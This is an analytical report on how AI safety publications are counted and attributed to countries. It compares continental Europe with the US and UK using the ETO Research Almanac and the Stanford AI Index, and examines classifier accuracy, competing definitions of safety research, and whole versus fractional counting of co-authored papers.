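# Counting and Comparing AI Safety Research from Continental Europe and the English-Speaking Hubs

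## What is being compared, and with what tools

AI safety research is work on making artificial intelligence systems do what people intend, with as little harm as possible. Researchers publish much of it as papers, and the titles, authors, employers and references are public. Several organisations use this information to estimate how much safety research each country produces.

Two such estimates rank Germany and Britain in opposite order. The Research Almanac, a public dashboard run by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University in Washington, lists 2,588 AI safety papers for Germany and 2,471 for Britain from 2019 to 2024. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly statistical survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), lists 68 papers for Germany and 103 for Britain at six leading AI conferences in 2025.

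Both figures could be correct. ETO counts English-language articles published anywhere over six years and identifies the safety ones with a machine-learning model. Stanford HAI counts papers accepted at six conferences in a single year and searches by keyword for "responsible AI", which includes privacy and fairness as well as safety. A 2022 journal article from Stuttgart on testing driver-assistance software could count for Germany in the Almanac but not in the conference figures. A 2025 conference paper from London on keeping training data private could count for the UK in the conference figures but not in the Almanac. The disagreement may therefore come from where people in each country publish, the years covered, or what each organisation means by safety, and the two totals alone are not enough to tell which.

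### The records behind a count

Bibliometrics is the statistical study of publications. Researchers in the field mostly work from catalogues of papers rather than reading the papers. The Almanac uses a catalogue called the Merged Academic Corpus, which, according to ETO's *Documentation*, holds over 280 million scholarly articles from five sources. One of these sources is OpenAlex, an open catalogue that Stanford HAI uses for its figures on AI publications in general.

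Each article in such a database has a record: a title, an abstract (the authors' short summary), a year, a venue (the journal, conference or online archive where it appeared), the authors and their organisations, and the works it cites. Many records are incomplete. In ETO's corpus, about half the articles have no abstract, a quarter have no venue and a fifth have no author. Those figures cover all of scholarship, including old work, but a new AI paper can have an incomplete record too. dblp's *40th AAAI 2026* (2026), a page in an open catalogue of computer science, lists the papers from a special track on AI alignment at one of the large conferences. The first entry has six names, a title and page numbers but no organisations, so assigning that paper to a country requires another source.

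Papers are assigned to countries by affiliation, meaning the organisations that authors name on their papers, regardless of nationality. If a researcher from Munich works at Oxford, her papers count for Britain. If she then moves to Zurich, her new papers count for Switzerland, but her earlier ones still count for Britain. ETO's software standardises the spelling of each institution's name, then looks up its country in a public register of research organisations or, failing that, estimates it with ETO's own model. It finds no country for 28% of the distinct organisations in the corpus. Counting by affiliation measures where people work, so continental Europe gets no credit for researchers it trained who then left for London or California.

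A citation is a reference from one paper to another. Databases record these links, so an analyst can count how many later papers cite a given article. Older articles have had longer to collect citations, so ETO ranks each article against others from the same year. In the Almanac, a top-cited paper is among the 10% most cited AI safety papers of its publication year.

Where a paper appears matters more in AI than in most fields. In much of science, a result becomes official when a journal publishes it, after peer review that can take a year or longer. Computer scientists also treat papers at their main conferences as full publications. Conference reviewers judge complete papers to a fixed deadline, and accepted papers come out within months. Preprints are faster still because authors post them on a public server such as arXiv without waiting for review. Speed matters a lot in AI because a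 company may replace the model under study before a journal can publish the study.

Much AI research still appears in journals. For 2024, Stanford HAI counts about 124,000 AI publications in journals, and roughly 62,000 each in conference proceedings and preprint archives. Some of those preprints will be counted as journal or conference papers once accepted. Any count restricted to a few famous conferences favours countries whose researchers aim for them, and misses researchers who write for engineering or medical journals.

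The same work may also appear as a preprint, then a conference paper, then a longer journal article, and would count as three papers if the records weren't merged. ETO treats two records as duplicates if, for instance, they share two of four features: the title, the abstract, the list of references, and the DOI (a publication's permanent identifier). The merged article takes the earliest year on any of its records, so a preprint from December 2024 that a conference accepts in 2025 counts as a 2024 paper in the Almanac but a 2025 paper in the conference figures.

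### From papers to a comparison

It takes six steps to get from these records to a statement such as "Europe produces less safety research than the English-speaking centres", and each step involves a rule that somebody chose.

1. Select the papers. Specialists disagree about what belongs to the field, and two careful counters may be looking at different literatures: ETO leaves out most research on privacy-preserving machine learning, while privacy is one of Stanford HAI's four headings.
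2. Assign each paper to countries and institutions. Papers with missing affiliations drop out of the national totals, and the losses can be far larger than the gap between Britain and Germany; in Stanford HAI's data, 39% of all AI publications from 2024 have no known country.
3. Count. A paper with one author in Munich and one in Oxford can earn Germany and Britain a full paper each, which is whole counting, or half a paper each, which is fractional counting, and countries that collaborate a lot look bigger under whole counting. ETO counts whole papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), a comparison of universities and companies, uses fractions. Another option is to look only at the first author, usually the person who did most of the work. *Whose fairness?* (2026), a study of research on AI bias, reports both: the United States has 55.4% of papers on general fairness and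 bias mitigation when all authors count, and 58.3% when only first authors do.
4. Weight by citations, so that a paper many others build on counts for more than one that nobody reads. Citations take years to accumulate, and they also follow fame.
5. Adjust for size, by dividing a country's total by its population or its number of researchers. Small denominators throw up strange leaders: in Stanford HAI's figures for AI patents per inhabitant, Luxembourg comes second in the world.
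6. Infer use. A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. When its staff cite a paper they may have adopted the method or merely mentioned it, and they can also adopt a method without citing anyone.

An error in selecting papers affects the later measures too. If the selection rule lets in a few hundred German papers on industrial quality control that most safety researchers would not consider part of their field, Germany's total and its output per researcher will both be too high. Its citation average will also shift, up or down depending on how often engineers cite each other.

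### The two sides

Safety work in the English-speaking world clusters in a handful of Anglophone hubs, chiefly the San Francisco Bay Area, London, Oxford and Cambridge. The published tables give figures by country and institution, not by city, so this comparison has to use national figures for the United States and the United Kingdom as proxies for the hubs. These proxies are loose, especially for the United States, where much of the work comes from far outside the Bay Area. Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh has the most safety papers of any institution in the Almanac, with 646, compared with 445 for Stanford and 412 for Berkeley.

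Continental Europe here means the EU countries except Ireland, plus Switzerland, Norway and their neighbours. Britain is counted with the Anglophone group because of where safety work and its institutions developed. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, traces British concern about catastrophic risks to around 2012 and to the progress of companies such as DeepMind in London, and describes the country as a global leader in coordinating AI safety efforts. Nature's *A global capital for AI safety is emerging* (2026) similarly argues that Britain's influence is growing.

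Other people define Europe differently, and the definition makes a large difference. Britain's total in the Almanac is nearly as big as Germany's, so including Britain makes Europe's total much larger. Stanford HAI uses the World Bank's regions, which put Britain in "Europe and Central Asia" along with Turkey and Kazakhstan. Britain has to be removed from a figure like that before it can be compared with the hubs' output. Subtracting Britain's whole total removes too much, because a paper written jointly in Paris and London should still count as continental.

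The comparison leaves out much of the world. Canada and Australia are English-speaking and produce a fair amount of safety research, but they are not among the main hubs. China, which has the most papers in Stanford HAI's conference count for 2025, is also excluded, so the side that ranks higher here does not necessarily lead the world.

### Four questions a comparison can answer

ETO's *Who cares about trust?* argues that tracking the field can show who is leading it and what funders and policymakers might do to speed it up. But "leading" can be defined in several ways, and people who use these figures do not all need the same definition.

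Governments often start with volume. CEPA, a think tank on European and transatlantic policy, lists Germany among the countries that set up a national AI safety institute after the first wave of 2024. An official staffing such an institute wants to know how many people in the country already publish on safety and where they work, so a total and a list of institutions are a reasonable place to begin. The Almanac suits this use. ETO offers it for questions such as how much European authors contribute to the robotics literature. ETO's *Documentation* for the dashboard also warns against using it on its own to decide which countries are "ahead" or "behind", since published research is only one part of what a country does with a technology.

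A research funder cares more about the quality of papers than their number. One such funder is the Alignment Project, a UK government-led fund that offers researchers grants of up to £1 million and up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. Citations are the usual stand-in for quality, and using them reverses the order of the two countries in the Almanac, where Britain has more top-cited papers than Germany. Whether citations measure quality is disputed.

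Research can also be compared by efficiency, meaning output relative to people and money. Chatham House's *The UK can cement its place in the global AI race* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI talent when it describes Singapore as punching above its weight given its smaller workforce. Efficiency also matters to a philanthropist who could fund a new group in Berlin or more desks in London. Publication databases lack the headcounts and budgets needed to calculate it, so people have started to collect them separately. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* describes one researcher's attempt in the spring of 2026 to find every AI safety organisation and establish or estimate its staff and annual spending. The project was for MATS Research, which trains newcomers to the field. Even with good headcounts, the average output of existing researchers does not show how much the next one would add, which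 is what the philanthropist would be paying for.

Influence is the hardest of the four to measure. People trying to make AI systems safer want to know about uptake, meaning whether a lab ran a new test, adopted a defence or altered a design because of the research. A paper can have thousands of academic citations without any uptake. Evidence of uptake is mostly outside the publication databases, in company documents such as system cards, which are frontier labs' reports on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards.

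## Deciding which papers count as AI safety research

A paper counts toward a country's safety total in the Almanac only if ETO's database contains it and its record has an English title or abstract. One model must then label it as AI research, and another must label it as safety research. Papers can be wrongly excluded or included at each step. For this comparison, it matters whether these errors are equally common for papers from Munich and Oxford.

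### What the database contains and what it misses

ETO's Merged Academic Corpus combines large general catalogues (The Lens, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar) with the preprint server arXiv and Papers with Code, a free platform for machine-learning papers. ETO's software merges duplicates less well when records contain little information, so some papers may still count twice.

The English-language rule probably excludes few AI papers from continental Europe. AI researchers publish mostly in English, although only about two-thirds of the articles in the whole corpus have an English title. Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham (2023), in *Identifying AI Research*, found English text for 96% of papers from the top AI conferences. The rule would still exclude a German engineering article with no English title or abstract.

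New papers take time to reach the corpus, and ETO warns that the latest two years may be seriously incomplete. The Almanac's current tables stop at 2024, which avoids most of this problem but leaves out a period of very fast growth. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* counts papers at three leading conferences since 2019 and finds that three-quarters of the safety papers date from 2025 and 2026.

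The corpus also leaves out forum posts and most lab blog posts, which safety researchers use a lot, and work that companies never release. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, point out that no peer-reviewed conference deals only with AI safety and that the newest work often comes out as preprints and blog posts. To assemble 1,780 safety papers, they had to supplement an existing collection with papers from 35 labs and individual researchers.

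Counting only formal papers probably leaves out more work from the Anglophone hubs than from continental Europe. In *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, Riedel and Deibel (2020) collected research on the safety of "transformative" AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. They tracked 17 organisations with a safety focus, nearly all in the United States or Britain. Counting work from any organisation, they found that technical safety papers in formal outlets fell from 92 in 2019 to 82 in 2020. When they included blog posts and other web content, the total rose from 125 to 161. They describe their selection of posts as haphazard, and a typical post is a smaller piece of work than a paper. Some work doesn't appear even as a post. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) note in *AI safety* that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the 17 and based in Berkeley, had decided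 not to publish most of its research.

In 2020, web content added 79 items to Riedel and Deibel's count. Additions of that size would make no difference to the lead of the United States in the Almanac, where it has 11,829 papers. But Germany leads Britain by only 117 papers, and counting a few years of British blog posts could close that gap.

Unpublished company work is harder to assign to one side. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* points out that technology companies would describe safety as part of their ordinary work, much of which never becomes a paper. Leaving this work out seems to further undercount the English-speaking hubs, where most frontier labs are, but it can also undercount continental Europe. If engineers at a German carmaker test a driver-assistance system and file the results internally, that is unpublished safety work too, at least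 by ETO's definition. ETO says it cannot tell how much research goes unpublished.

### ETO's definition

ETO wrote its own definition because it found no widely accepted one. A paper qualifies if its main subject is making AI systems do their intended job in real-world use, with few harmful side effects. The definition specifies real-world use because a system can pass its developers' tests and still fail later on unfamiliar data or under attack.

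This covers a lot of ground:

- robustness, which is whether a system keeps working when its inputs are noisy, unusual or chosen by an attacker
- explainability, which is whether people can understand why a system produced a given output
- unwanted bias in systems or in their training data
- alignment with human values and intentions, including how to specify a goal so that the system pursues what its designers meant
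- monitoring, control, and testing in the settings where people use the system
- training for users and developers, and AI systems that cooperate with people.

ETO leaves out most privacy work, research agendas, studies of the research field itself, and philosophical arguments about what fairness or ethics should mean. A paper on how to make an AI system follow utilitarian ethics would probably count, but a paper arguing that developers should prefer utilitarianism would probably not. Papers on side effects count only if the effects are direct, so an article on how AI might eventually destabilise governments doesn't qualify. Public policy papers are less likely to count, even when they discuss AI safety, because they mostly deal with developers' incentives rather than with the systems.

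Some of these exclusions probably lower the hubs' totals. Riedel and Deibel have a category for forecasting, governance and deployment strategy, and several of the organisations they tracked specialise in it. ETO would leave out much of that work. But ETO's definition also includes a lot of engineering research by people who might never call themselves safety researchers. ETO made the definition broad on purpose and warns that people concerned mainly with longer-term risks may have a different body of research in mind.

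### How a model applies the definition

The model that identifies AI research was trained on papers from arXiv, where authors file their papers under subject categories and volunteer editors correct misfiled ones. Schoeberl and colleagues used papers in six categories, including machine learning and robotics, as examples of AI research and all other arXiv papers as examples of non-AI research. A safety paper filed only under computer security would have been used as an example of non-AI research.

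In a test on arXiv papers held back for that purpose, 89% of the papers the AI model labelled deserved the label (precision), and the model labelled 87% of the papers that deserved it (recall). It recognised only 81% of papers from the top AI conferences, which are the papers specialists would think of first.

For the safety model, ETO staff labelled 2,806 articles as safety research or not, based on their titles and abstracts. Other researchers independently labelled 256 of these articles. Both groups had the written definition, and their labels agreed 75% of the time. Some of that agreement comes from chance. If both had labelled a random 31% of the articles as safety research, they would still have agreed about 57% of the time. (The 31% is an estimate for a related set of articles, worked out below.)

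A few thousand examples is not many for training a model, so ETO added 15,000 unlabelled AI articles and wrote 83 simple rules, each of which gives a rough label to the articles it applies to. Sixty-nine of the rules are based on particular words, phrases or dates in an article's title, abstract, venue or year. The other 14 are based on which group of similarly worded articles an article belongs to. ETO kept only rules with a precision of at least 74% on a development set. About five rules applied to the average article, and they conflicted on roughly a tenth of articles. ETO combined the rules to produce a provisional label for each training article, then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that something belongs to a category, to those labels.

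So the model learned mainly from the rules, and the human labels served to develop and check them. This reduces the amount of hand labeling needed, but rules based on vocabulary go out of date. Schoeberl and colleagues make the same point about keyword searches for AI research, since the typical terms of 2022 differ from those of 2012. ETO launched the Almanac in May 2023 and has listed no retraining of the safety model in its log of major changes since then. A 2024 paper about "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its restrictions, may contain few of the words that marked a safety paper when ETO wrote its rules. Researchers near the frontier labs probably take up new topics sooner, in which case the model will miss more of the hubs' papers than of continental Europe's.

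### How often the model is wrong

ETO tested the safety model on a validation set of articles kept out of training. Precision was 73.1%, so about a quarter of the papers labelled as safety research were something else. Recall was 79.8%, meaning the model missed about a fifth of the actual safety papers.

ETO also publishes two combined scores, which can be used to work out how common safety papers were in the validation set, a figure ETO doesn't state. The F1 score is a kind of average of precision and recall, equal to 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). For safety papers it is 76.3%. The macro-averaged F1, 82.5%, is the plain average of the F1 for safety papers and the F1 for all other papers. The F1 for other papers must therefore be 2 × 82.5 − 76.3 = 88.7%.

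Let *p* be the share of safety papers in the validation set. As shares of the whole set:

- the model correctly labels 0.798*p* as safety research
- it misses 0.202*p*
- it wrongly labels 0.294*p*, because wrong labels make up 26.9% of all safety labels
- it correctly leaves alone everything else, which is 1 − 1.294*p*.

The F1 for other papers is twice the correctly ignored share, divided by that same amount plus the two kinds of error:

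2(1 − 1.294*p*) ÷ [2(1 − 1.294*p*) + 0.294*p* + 0.202*p*] = 0.887

Solving this gives *p* ≈ 0.309, so about 31% of the validation set was safety research. For every 1,000 articles, the results would look like this:

| | Safety papers | Other papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as safety | 247 | 91 | 338 |
| Not labelled as safety | 62 | 600 | 662 |
| Total | 309 | 691 | 1,000 |

The model wrongly labelled 91 of the 691 other papers, or about 13%.

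The model can't be wrongly labelling 13% of non-safety papers across all AI research, because safety would then appear to make up at least 13% of the total. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* and its successor a year later, *Still a drop in the bucket*, both put the share at about 2%.

This is probably because the validation articles were unusually hard to classify. ETO had collected many of its hand-labelled articles from conferences, workshops and online collections connected to safety. A paper from a safety workshop that isn't quite about safety is much easier to mislabel than a paper on compressing video.

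Precision in the full corpus is therefore unknown, and it depends heavily on how often the model labels non-safety papers as safety, which nobody has measured. ETO's *AI safety*, the Almanac's page on the field, puts the American total at 11,829 papers, or 21% of all safety papers, which implies about 56,000 in all. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* gives nearly 200,000 papers on AI in medicine as roughly 10% of AI research, which implies about two million AI papers. If the model wrongly labels 0.5% of the non-safety papers, about 10,000 of the 56,000 are mistakes and precision is about 83%. At 1%, precision falls to 65%, and at 2% it falls to 29%. These are rough estimates from rounded figures, but they show that the published 73.1% is a poor guide to the Almanac's totals.

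Schoeberl and colleagues had the same difficulty with AI research in general. They could not calculate precision for the full corpus because nobody had labelled it, so they compared four ways of finding AI papers. Together, the methods selected about five million papers, but all four agreed on only 595,000. Even so, the American share was 13% or 14% under every method, and the share of the 27 EU countries, which include Ireland but not Britain, stayed between 14% and 16%. China's share varied more, from 35% to 44%. Methods can disagree about many individual papers and still give similar national shares, as long as the errors are spread fairly evenly across countries.

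It is not known whether the mislabelled papers are spread evenly across countries. If every country had the same proportion of them, all the totals would be too high and Germany would still be ahead of Britain. But if 73.1% of the British papers are correctly labelled and fewer than 69.8% of the German ones are, Britain has more real safety papers. A gap of just over three percentage points could easily arise if one country publishes more industrial research that resembles safety work. ETO doesn't publish precision by country. Somebody could estimate it by reading a random sample of each country's labelled papers, though the sample would have to be large to detect a difference this small.

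### How the boundary moves the ranking

Even a perfect classifier would depend on the definition behind it, and the most consequential choice for Europe may be whether to include explainability.

Explainability has long had a large weight in counts of safety research. In 2020, Juric and colleagues at the University of Zagreb made an early attempt to measure the field. They searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for papers from 1985 to 2019 in 11 areas, including explainability and "reward hacking", in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. They adjusted each search in Scopus until about 90% of the results they sampled were relevant. They left out topics for which they couldn't write a precise enough search, such as verifying AI systems.

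Juric and colleagues found that the number of papers grew strongly from 2015, and that explainability and interpretability contributed more to this growth than any other topic. There were very few papers on AI policy before 2018. But they judged alignment with human values to be the most important topic in the long term, and they doubted that explanations would keep people safe from a system that could produce plausible but false ones. Their precision of 90% was higher than ETO's, but they had no measure of recall, so they could not tell how many papers they had missed. They did not rank countries.

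Toner and Acharya (2022) compared regions in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, written at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown centre that runs ETO. They started from a map that groups papers by who cites whom, looked for groups in which at least 5% of papers used safety keywords and at least half were about AI, and found 42. After reading titles and sampling abstracts, they kept eight groups with 15,197 papers in total: 6,154 in robustness, 5,004 in interpretability and 4,039 in reward learning, which is research on systems that learn their goals from people. The share of relevant papers ranged from about 60% in some robotics groups to 96% in the largest robustness group.

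The United States led in interpretability, robustness and reward learning, but continental Europe's position depended on the topic. The EU was a close second in interpretability, second in reward learning with little recent growth, and only level with a group called "Rest of World" in robustness. The EU figures don't include Britain, which was grouped with Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Toner and Acharya suggest that European data protection law may have encouraged research on explanations, because some people read it as giving a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Whatever the cause, a count that includes interpretability will make continental Europe look stronger than a count of robustness alone.

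Privacy has a similar effect. In *Responsible AI*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) searched the titles and keywords of AI papers for 14 terms, including "explainab\*", "fair\*", "safety", "privacy" and "security" (the asterisk stands for any ending). They ended up with 17,799 articles from 2015 to 2023, heavily concentrated in privacy and security. France's national research organisation, CNRS, produced 183 of them, more than any other institution, compared with 122 from Carnegie Mellon and 108 from Oxford.

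Such a wide search picks up some unrelated work. For example, the search term "discriminat\*" matches "discriminative model", a technical term that has nothing to do with unfair treatment.

Zhang and colleagues also looked at a much smaller set of 380 articles that use the phrase "responsible AI" or "responsible artificial intelligence". The University of Texas at Austin is first with 16 papers, and the highest-ranked continental institution is Umeå University in Sweden, third with 11. Bologna, Amsterdam, Delft and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology are also on the list. Continental Europe is still well represented, but by different universities, and no French institution, including CNRS, is among the leaders any longer. With so few papers per institution, two or three more would change the order.

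The Almanac's own list of the ten most productive safety institutions doesn't include CNRS either. One plausible reason is that ETO excludes most privacy research, though it also has its own rules for matching papers to institutions.

Other researchers define safety research much more narrowly. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences. The safety category covered work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. Ethics had its own category, as did reliability and explanation for narrower systems. This scheme classified 2,182 papers, about 3%, as safety research. It would exclude much of the explainability and bias research that ETO counts.

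A count of AI safety papers can more than double if it includes papers on AI ethics and papers that mix the two subjects. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. Based on their keywords, 2,874 were purely about safety, 2,959 were purely about ethics, and 609 were mixed.

Broad and narrow definitions are both reasonable. Riedel and Deibel include a paper only if concern about transformative AI motivated it. They argue that their database would otherwise fill up with papers on subjects such as adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a model), most of which researchers would have written anyway. This makes sense for a donor who wants to support work on extreme risks. But it requires guessing authors' motives, which Riedel and Deibel admit is subjective, and it could put continental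 Europe at a disadvantage. If researchers in Berkeley and Saarbrücken publish equally useful defences against the same attack, only the Berkeley paper may qualify, because its authors mention transformative AI and belong to organisations known for worrying about it.

Silva also objects to narrow definitions, arguing that a field which claims to protect humanity shouldn't leave racial harm to other fields. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race. A broad definition avoids this problem but makes the count less useful to anyone who wants to know how much work goes into preventing a loss of control over AI.

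The counts below cover different years and sources, so they are not directly comparable. They show how many different things people have measured under similar names.

| Count | What qualifies | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| ETO, 2019–2024 | English-language AI articles that fit a broad definition of safety | about 56,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2015–2023 | AI articles matching any of 14 "responsible AI" terms | 17,799 |
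| Toner and Acharya, published 2022 | Eight groups of papers on robustness, interpretability and reward learning | 15,197 |
| Silva, 2020–2025 | Papers at ten conferences on the safety of highly capable systems | 2,182 |
| Riedel and Deibel, 2016–2020 | Formal publications from 17 organisations, motivated by transformative AI | about 360 |

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, used one of the narrower definitions. It included only work on preventing large-scale accidents or misuse, and found 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Even researchers at Georgetown have used several definitions. ETO describes a study of "trustworthy AI" by two CSET researchers who took their keywords from an American government framework for AI risk and found 18 groups of papers, while Toner and Acharya had eight.

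An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose Country A specialises in explainability and Country B in alignment, and they publish the following numbers of papers:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 800 | 100 |
| Robustness | 150 | 150 |
| Alignment | 50 | 350 |
| **Total, broad definition** | **1,000** | **600** |
| **Total without explainability** | **200** | **500** |
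| **Alignment only** | **50** | **350** |

Applying different definitions to the same papers changes which country produces more safety research. Under the broad definition, Country A produces two-thirds more than Country B. Without explainability, Country B produces two and a half times as much as Country A, and if only alignment counts, seven times as much.

A classifier can widen the gap further. Suppose it finds 90% of explainability papers, because most of them use the word, 80% of robustness papers, and 60% of alignment papers, whose vocabulary is newer. Under the broad definition, it would report 870 papers for Country A and 420 for Country B, so Country A would appear to have more than twice as many papers as Country B when it actually has two-thirds more. The classifier's overall recall would be about 81%, almost the same as the figure ETO publishes for its own model, so readers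 could not detect the problem from overall recall alone.

Real countries are less specialised than this, but Toner and Acharya's results suggest that continental Europe does lean towards interpretability. Separate totals for each topic would let readers add up only the topics they consider safety research. The Almanac now has separate pages for adversarial machine learning and for AI and information privacy, so readers can at least compare countries on those two subjects.

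## Assigning papers to countries and institutions

The Almanac's national totals are based on the affiliations that authors list under their names, such as "Department of Computer Science, ETH Zurich". ETO has to match millions of these affiliations to organisations, and then the organisations to countries.

### From an address to a country

According to its *Merged Academic Corpus* documentation, ETO works from the raw affiliation text and ignores the cleaned-up versions that some of its sources supply. Its matching model, updated in October 2025, links each organisation to its entry in the public Research Organization Registry (ROR), and ETO takes the country from that entry. If an organisation has no entry, ETO uses the model's estimate of the country or leaves it blank.

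The country comes from the organisation's entry, not directly from the author's address. This can affect the result for a company with offices in several countries, but not for a university with one campus.

According to its documentation, ETO's *Research Almanac* credits a country with one full paper if at least one author lists an organisation there, even if that author has since moved. A paper with two authors from the University of Texas and one from the University of Tokyo counts once for the United States and once for Japan. The same rule applies to organisations, so each university also gets credit for one full paper.

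### One paper, five ways of counting

Suppose five people write a paper on detecting deception in language models. Three work at a Swiss university, one at a German institute and one at an American company. The first author is at the Swiss university. The corresponding author, who handles questions about the paper, is at the German institute.

Waltman and van Eck (2015), in *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method*, define the main ways to share out the credit. Applied to this paper, they give:

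| Method | Switzerland | Germany | United States | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole counting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Fractional, by author | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Fractional, by country | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| First author only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Corresponding author only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Under whole counting, this paper is counted three times. Adding the Swiss and German totals to get a continental figure would count it twice. Treating continental Europe as a single unit would solve the problem, but that requires a list of the individual papers, and the Almanac publishes only totals.

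Fractional counting doesn't always reduce Europe's share of the credit. Here the continental countries get two credits to America's one under whole counting, and 0.8 to 0.2 when each author gets an equal share. Dividing the credit equally by country gives the one American as much as the three Swiss authors together. Waltman and van Eck prefer to divide it by author or by address because, if nine of ten authors work in one place, those nine probably did more than half the work.

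None of these methods can show who did what. First-author counting doesn't work in fields that list authors alphabetically. Waltman and van Eck accept that equal shares misrepresent many individual papers, but argue that the errors mostly cancel out over a whole country's output. That seems reasonable unless one country's researchers regularly contribute less to joint projects.

Whole counting measures how many papers a country took part in, while fractional counting comes closer to measuring how much it contributed. An official looking for people in Germany with experience of safety research would want the whole count, since a German co-author is useful to know about even on a mostly American paper. A comparison of how much research Europe and the hubs produce should use fractional counts. Waltman and van Eck consider fractional counting essential for comparing countries, although their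 main argument concerns citation averages across different fields, not totals. In response to the complaint that fractional counting discourages collaboration, they argue that it is neutral and that whole counting gives collaboration an unfair advantage.

### Who gains from whole counting

Whole counting favours countries whose researchers often work with people abroad. Small countries may gain most, because a researcher in Denmark has fewer potential co-authors at home than one in the United States.

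Waltman and van Eck tested the effect on the 25 countries with the most publications, using journal articles and reviews from 2009 and 2010 in all sciences. The fractions here are by address, but fractions by author gave almost the same results.

| Country | Whole count | Fractional count | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 44,806 | 25,936 | 42% |
| Belgium | 34,518 | 21,578 | 37% |
| Denmark | 23,493 | 14,795 | 37% |
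| Sweden | 40,118 | 25,773 | 36% |
| Netherlands | 62,458 | 41,976 | 33% |
| England | 163,121 | 111,057 | 32% |
| France | 129,845 | 91,369 | 30% |
| Germany | 179,586 | 127,200 | 29% |
| Italy | 104,383 | 78,398 | 25% |
| Spain | 90,324 | 67,672 | 25% |
| Poland | 38,886 | 30,902 | 21% |
| United States | 693,107 | 580,142 | 16% |

Whole counting helps the small countries of north-western Europe, and Switzerland most of all, because their researchers publish a lot with foreigners, not because the countries are small. Some small countries publish little with foreigners and gain less. Poland publishes slightly less than Sweden and falls by only 21%, while Taiwan falls by 12% and Turkey by 9%.

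Under whole counting, the ten continental countries in the table have 748,417 papers, 8% more than the United States. Under fractional counting, they have about 525,600, 9% fewer than the United States. Part of the difference comes from adding national totals under whole counting, because a paper from Paris and Munich counts once for France and again for Germany.

If AI safety papers followed the same pattern, the Almanac's 11,829 American papers would shrink to about 9,900 and Germany's 2,588 to about 1,830. The American lead over Germany would grow from 4.6 times to 5.4 times. Britain's 2,471 would become about 1,680 at England's rate, leaving Germany narrowly ahead. England's rate may be too high for Britain, because a paper from Oxford and Edinburgh counts as international in the data. These estimates are rough because the proportions come from all of science more than a decade ago. The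 share of papers with authors in several countries rose from 4.6% in 1981 to 21.5% in 2010, and if it has kept rising, whole counting now inflates totals even more.

*A Bibliometric Analysis of Highly Cited Artificial Intelligence Publications* (2024) has figures for AI itself, though only for highly cited journal articles:

| Country | Any author | First author | Corresponding author |
|---|---|---|---|
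| United States | 45% | 35% | 36% |
| China | 16% | 12% | 13% |
| United Kingdom | 13% | 8.6% | 9.0% |
| Germany | 6.9% | 3.9% | 4.2% |

Counting papers by first author instead of any author cuts Germany's share by 43%, Britain's by 34% and America's by 22%. If those reductions held for the Almanac, Germany would have about 1,460 safety papers and Britain about 1,630. Highly cited papers may be more international than ordinary ones, and the German figure rests on only 166 articles, but Germany's lead over Britain in the Almanac is small enough for the counting method to reverse it. America's lead over both countries grows under either set of figures.

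### The nationality of a company

Google has staff in London and Zurich who publish research. ROR lists the British branch separately as *Google (United Kingdom)*, located in London, with Google (United States) as its parent. Dimensions, another research database, also gives multinationals one entry per country. A paper signed "Google, London" counts for Britain if ETO's model matches it to the British entry, but for the United States if the model matches it to the parent entry.

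ETO gives "Google UK" as an example of a name that its model should recognise as a variant of "Google". Matching such names correctly makes the company's total more accurate, but may also cause British papers to be counted as American. The Almanac lists one country for each company, and ETO doesn't explain whether it assigns all papers from a company's foreign offices to that country.

Under whole counting, Switzerland could lose only papers whose sole Swiss-based authors work for Google. If Google staff in Zurich write a paper with a colleague at ETH Zurich, Switzerland still gets a full paper. Under fractional counting, it would lose the Google authors' shares even on joint papers. The error can also favour Europe. Robert Bosch, the only European company among the Almanac's ten most productive, has 93 papers and is listed as German, so papers by its American staff might count for Germany.

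Google DeepMind is even harder to assign to a country. It began in London in 2010, Google bought it in 2014, and in 2023 it merged with the company's Google Brain research division. Its headquarters are in London, and it has research centres in Canada, France, Germany and the United States. Since the merger, readers haven't been able to tell from the affiliation "Google DeepMind" alone which country an author works in. The legal structure helps little, because DeepMind's accounts for 2024 describe a British company that relies on other companies in the group for specialist research talent.

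DeepMind isn't among the Almanac's ten most productive companies, though 76 papers would be enough for tenth place. ETO may be counting its papers under Google, splitting them among several names, or recording fewer than 76. Counting DeepMind's papers as British or American makes no difference to the Anglophone total, but it could matter for Britain's position against Germany, which is only 117 papers ahead. Papers from DeepMind's French and German centres affect the main comparison because they could be counted on the Anglophone side.

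### Federations, joint posts and fellowships

ETO doesn't link parts of an organisation to the whole, so papers from "Google Research" and "Google Cloud Services" may count for two organisations. This doesn't affect national totals as long as both parts are assigned to the same country, but it can change the ranking of institutions a lot.

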